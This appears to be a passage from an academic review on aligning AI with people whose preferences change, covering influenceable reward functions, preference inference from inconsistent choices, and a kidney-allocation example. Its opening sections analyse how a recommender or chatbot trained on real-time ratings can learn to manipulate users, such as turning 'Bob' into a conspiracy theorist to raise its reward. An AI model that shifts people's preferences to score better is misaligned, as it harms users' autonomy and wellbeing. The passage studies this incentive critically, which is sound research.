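So far, the system has only had to follow changes that happen by themselves. A recommender or chatbot can also cause them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, each action $a$ in a state $s$ leads to a new state $s'$ and earns a reward. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both:

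$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a), \qquad R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

The first expression gives the chance of each new state of the world and of the person. The second gives the reward as the person in state θ would judge it, so someone can judge the same event good before they change and bad afterwards.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state, Bob rates this at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. Over ten steps, the totals depend on which Bob is judging:

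| System's behaviour | Original Bob judges every step | Conspiracy theorist judges every step | Bob judges each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows the content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shows it | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

The last column is −100 for the first step and +100 for each of the other nine. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time effectively uses this column, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The loss and gain cancel out over two steps, and changing Bob produces a net gain over three or more, so the system can learn to manipulate him without being programmed to.

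Shortening the system's time horizon would protect Bob, but not everyone. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so it is worthwhile only for a system that ignores the future. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no single time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Eight objectives

They then compare eight rules for whose judgement should count:

| Objective | How it scores the system's behaviour | Main problem |
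|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person judges each step as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | Ignores earlier objections, so changing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | Can lock in old preferences and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system judges each step | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
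| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would have without the system | Often leaves little the system may do |
| Myopic reward | The person judges only the present step | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences judges everything | Someone must decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must rate the result at least as good as having no system, and no other such result may be better for one version and worse for none | Often allows only doing nothing |

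A system that optimises initial reward can change a person's preferences as a side effect, even though it gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it fails often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every version of the person and how each action would change them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information. They are right about the choice between objectives, which more data would not settle. Bob's numbers could also describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him to like it, and many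 people would approve of that influence. The practical risk, however, depends on how easily real systems can change people, and the examples contain no data on that.

### Replies and studies of users

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this framework. It accepts that influence is unavoidable and not always bad, and aims to control that influence responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality. Like Carroll and colleagues, it classes RLHF with methods that favour later judgements, because people rate a response after reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people rate responses too early, before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out. Both descriptions are accurate, since flattery in a response can already affect people when they rate it, but they don't yet know the consequences of its advice.

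Recent studies show that regular use changes how people relate to chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to the model and disclosed more about themselves as the sessions went on. This happened in every experimental group, so personalising the model cannot be the whole explanation. The study can't show whether closeness leads to disclosure or the reverse.

The better evidence of influence comes from random assignment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations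 with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

This is good evidence that a system can change what its users choose next, but weaker evidence that their underlying preferences changed. People may just have learned what talking to an AI is like, as the café customer would have by going back. The experiments also didn't test Bob's situation, in which training rewards the system for the change. A researcher could test this by training one chatbot on ratings users give during conversations and another on ratings they give weeks later, randomly assigning people to one of the two, and comparing how much their preferences change.

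## Deciding which preference a system should follow

Suppose a person gives the kidney to the parent with two convictions on Monday and to the other patient on Friday. A hospital wants a system that allocates kidneys as this person would. Correctly predicting the person's choice next Monday wouldn't show that the system should follow that choice.

The best option depends on what happened during the week. Monday's answer is the better guide if the person was exhausted by Friday, and Friday's is better if they spent the week thinking about whether past crimes should count. An average makes sense if they lean slightly one way and answer with some random error, because several answers estimate the lean better than one. If they misread the question both times, or have no view, the system should follow neither answer. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about agents whose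 preferences change between learning about their options and choosing. The earlier preferences seem the right standard if the agent gave in to temptation, and the later ones if the agent fell ill or became a parent.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues call a change in preference legitimate if it comes from something like reflection, experience or new values. Changes from tiredness, wandering attention or cognitive bias are arbitrary, and a system should ignore them.

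The same record of choices can fit either kind. Some participants in the kidney study kept using many features in every session and often contradicted themselves. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case the system should show them more cases and wait. Or they may believe that such a serious decision calls for weighing everything, and then the system could follow their current preferences and point out the contradictions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why a person changed.

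Knowing why a preference changed wouldn't always be enough to decide which preference to follow, either. A news story about orphans might distract someone from the other features, or remind them of something they care about. Somebody still has to decide which causes of change are legitimate.

### Why behaviour fits many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce a policy $\pi$, the full list of what the person would do in every situation:

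$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still can't determine the reward function from it, because the planner is also unknown. Any reward function fits, since there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

Suppose the person always picks the parent when fresh and the other patient when tired. At least five explanations fit:

| What the person prefers | How they choose |
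|---|---|
| The parent | Correctly when fresh, wrongly when tired |
| The other patient | Correctly when tired, wrongly when fresh |
| Whichever patient they pick at the time | Always correctly |
| Neither patient | By a habit that ignores preferences |
| Whichever patient they don't pick | Always wrongly |

These explanations will always predict the same choices, so more data can't separate them. The last three look silly, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner together. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than $\pi$. The silly ones need only $\pi$ and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else", so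 they are among the shortest possible. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strongly tiredness, anchoring and every other bias distort the person's choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments, not a proof, that realistic explanations are longer. But even if that claim were wrong, simplicity would not be enough to identify a person's real preferences. Reversing both the preferences and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the real preferences and their exact opposites have explanations of nearly the same length.

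Looking at how someone decides can help show what they want. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. She takes the same action in both cases, although her preferences are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which outcome she wanted, provided they knew what each step in her thinking stood for.

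People often judge each other's wants and mistakes in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, that people's mistakes come from making reasonable use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, it would be implausible that someone always chooses wrongly, and decisions people made after longer thought would get more weight. On the contested kidney pair that Boerstler and colleagues timed, this would favour the answers people gave least often, because those were slower.

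### Assuming particular errors

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build specific errors into their model. Their agents may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. They may also discount future rewards hyperbolically, dividing the utility of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ sets how impatient they are.

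If $k$ is 1 and delays are measured in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4. So the agent plans to wait for the $110, then changes its mind on day 30. Naive agents don't foresee this change, while sophisticated agents do and try to avoid the temptation.

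In one test, the data show a person eating at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues, which does account for it, gives a probability of 59% that the person prefers the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour.

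The assumption about temptation lets the model infer from only three trips that the person prefers the option they chose less often. The human evidence for this inference is weak, since only 54% of 50 people shown the same trips agreed with it. Better evidence that people reason about temptation in this way comes from another experiment, in which 120 people who had already seen the agent visit the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of its next trip.

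Even if a model fits well and shows that a person discounts the future, it doesn't show that discounting is a mistake. Evans and colleagues assume it is when they treat the undiscounted utility as what the person values. A kidney researcher could similarly model the effect of tiredness, using the time of day and the number of questions already answered. If people passed over the parent mainly when tired, the model could predict this. The researcher would still have to decide that tired answers don't count, though few people would object.

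### Purifying preferences

Economists who purify preferences apply the same idea to whole sets of choices. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model that includes known biases, such as giving losses too much weight, then sets those biases to zero and calculates what the patient would have chosen.

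Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a perfectly consistent agent is hidden inside the person and that human psychology distorts its wishes. Nobody has explained how this inner agent would form its preferences. Finding an inconsistency also doesn't show where the error is. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received one wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference seems irrational, but either price could be mistaken.

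To test the idea of a hidden preference, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine him with unlimited intelligence, information and self-control, so that he knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would help his health. He may still be unable to determine from those facts whether the pleasure or the health benefit matters more. If so, he would still feel drawn to the more prominent item, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave him with no stable preference between the two.

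The argument shows only that purification can fail. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that does not assume an inner agent. This version relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of the process that produced them. This answers the psychological objection, but attitudes can usually be made to fit in more than one way. The person with the kidney could restore consistency by changing either Monday's answer or Friday's.

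### Relying only on choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by what people choose, without guessing at hidden preferences. Roughly, their rule ranks $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If the choice between them changes with the wording, the default or the day, the rule gives no ranking and the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

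This requires separating the features of an option from the circumstances of the choice, which Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment when a particular person chooses does not carry over to someone else's decision, so it is an ancillary condition. If the parent's health had worsened by Friday, the person would have faced different options on the two days. Since nothing about the patients changed, the conflict is real and the rule ranks neither option above the other.

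Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings never form a cycle, but they assume that people also choose from sets of three or more options. Someone choosing from such a set has to pick something, and that choice breaks any cycle among the pairs. When people only make forced choices between two options, as in the kidney study, the rankings can still form a cycle.

The word "never" also causes problems when data are noisy. If a person accidentally picks the wrong patient 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over ten answers and 45% over sixty, so collecting more data would leave the rule with fewer rankings. A researcher could allow a small share of exceptions, or follow Bernheim and Rangel in removing suspect choices, such as those made by someone who was confused. But removing choices brings back the original dispute. When someone chooses differently in advance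 and in the moment, some people blame the later choice on poor self-control, while others think the earlier one was too detached from the experience. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone can't resolve this.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers lasting changes of the kind that follow emigration or parenthood. The question arose for him while he was deciding whether to adopt a child, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while his values as a parent might favour having the child. He proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values and choosing by a weighted average of their utilities:

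$$U(x) = \sum_k w_k\, u_k(x)$$

Here $u_k$ is the utility function of self $k$, and $w_k$ is how much that self counts. In the kidney case, suppose the weights on each feature changed during the week. The parent has three children and two convictions:

| | Per child | Per conviction | Parent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.6 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Friday | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Equal average | +0.45 | −0.5 | +0.35 |

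The average favours the parent because Monday's preference is stronger, but this depends on using the same scale for both days. If Friday's weights were five times as large, Friday's ranking of patients would be the same, but the parent's disadvantage that day would be 1.5 and the average would favour the other patient by 0.25. In a Bradley–Terry model, larger weights mean more consistent answers. Averaging fitted utilities would therefore give more influence to the day with more consistent answers, whether or not the person cared more that day.

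Choosing the weights is also difficult. Giving all the weight to one self brings back the problems that Carroll and colleagues found with judging by a person's initial or final preferences. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew discusses a test that accepts a government nudge if the people it affects judge that it made them better off. But if a nudge leads someone into a life-changing experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person has a unity that a collection of moments lacks. Someone who keeps a promise doesn't usually see doing so as a compromise with an earlier self.

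### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing for AI systems to follow. On their view, people form preferences from more basic reasons and values. People judge options by separate standards, such as need and responsibility, weigh these judgements against one another where they can, and then choose. A change at any step could produce a different preference. When the change comes from learning or better reasoning, a system could try to follow the preferences the person would have if they were better informed. But when the person's values themselves change, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

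They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would not assume it knew someone's preferences with certainty. When a choice was hard, it would help the person understand the options without claiming one was best. It would leave room for the person's values to develop, avoid manipulating the person, and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

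This fits kidney allocation in one respect, since the person answering the survey isn't the one who needs the kidney. Patients can reasonably ask for a rule that doesn't depend on which day someone answered a questionnaire. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers often ask raters whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it, so current training already uses preferences partly as evidence about standards.

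However, people have to say what a fair allocation is, and their answers may also change between Monday and Friday. Negotiation might make the result steadier by requiring people to defend their views to others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer an argument and a research agenda, not a test of this. A system can also stay neutral about a hard choice only if someone else will make it.

### Asking for reasons

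Developers can still collect better evidence than a list of choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people why they chose as they did, showing them their inconsistencies and giving them more cases, though they did not test any of these.

A person's reason for changing a preference can help show whether the change was legitimate. "I decided that past crimes shouldn't count" describes a change of view, while "I was rushing" describes an error. But a confident reason isn't enough to establish legitimacy, as the experiments with switched photographs showed.

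A developer should therefore treat a reason as a prediction. Someone who says that crimes no longer count should start choosing convicted patients in new pairs where those patients are otherwise better off, and should keep doing so weeks later. If their choices don't change, the reason probably doesn't explain Friday's answer. This test can't prove that the new view is better, but it can distinguish a real change from an explanation the person made up afterwards.

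### Showing people their inconsistencies

When Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed students about conflicts between their answers on bets, most of the students eventually changed an answer.

Experts revise their answers too. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles devised by Maurice Allais:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
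| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Savage at first preferred the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2, which broke the axioms of his own theory. He then pictured each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. On the other 11, the first option always pays $500,000, while the second pays $2.5 million on ten and nothing on one. The two choices are therefore the same once he ignores those 89 tickets. This persuaded him that his axioms were right. As Infante and colleagues point out, the theory requires the two answers to match but doesn't determine which one he should change.

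Not everyone finds such arguments convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments from 1974 in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to problems like this one. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. They may have come to understand the problem better, or they may have deferred to the person arguing.

A developer can reduce the pressure by showing both kidney answers side by side, in random order, and letting the person keep either, change both or say that they can't decide. To test whether this helps, the developer could randomly assign people to see their conflicting answers or to answer the same pairs again. If the first group's answers were more stable a month later, and more consistent on new pairs, the exercise would have done more than make people remember what they had said.

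### Asking again or abstaining

Repeating a question works well against random error. If someone picks the parent with a fixed probability of 80%, the majority of five independent answers goes against their usual choice only about 6% of the time. The answers must be far enough apart in time that the person isn't just repeating the last one from memory. For someone whose probability is 50%, the majority of five is equally likely to go either way.

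Many changed answers may come from people who are close to undecided, as the repeated sacrificial dilemmas suggested. The system shouldn't automatically use a third answer to break the tie for them. If their answers are still split nearly evenly after several repeats, and they give no reason that predicts their other choices, the system has little basis for claiming to know what they prefer.

The system can then abstain, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule implies and as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for an assistant facing a hard choice. Abstaining does little harm when the user can decide for themselves. In kidney allocation, however, the system would abstain mostly on contested pairs, where the people running it most need an answer, and someone still has to receive the kidney. The hospital therefore needs a fallback that it has chosen in advance and can defend to patients, such as time on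 the waiting list, a committee's decision or a lottery.
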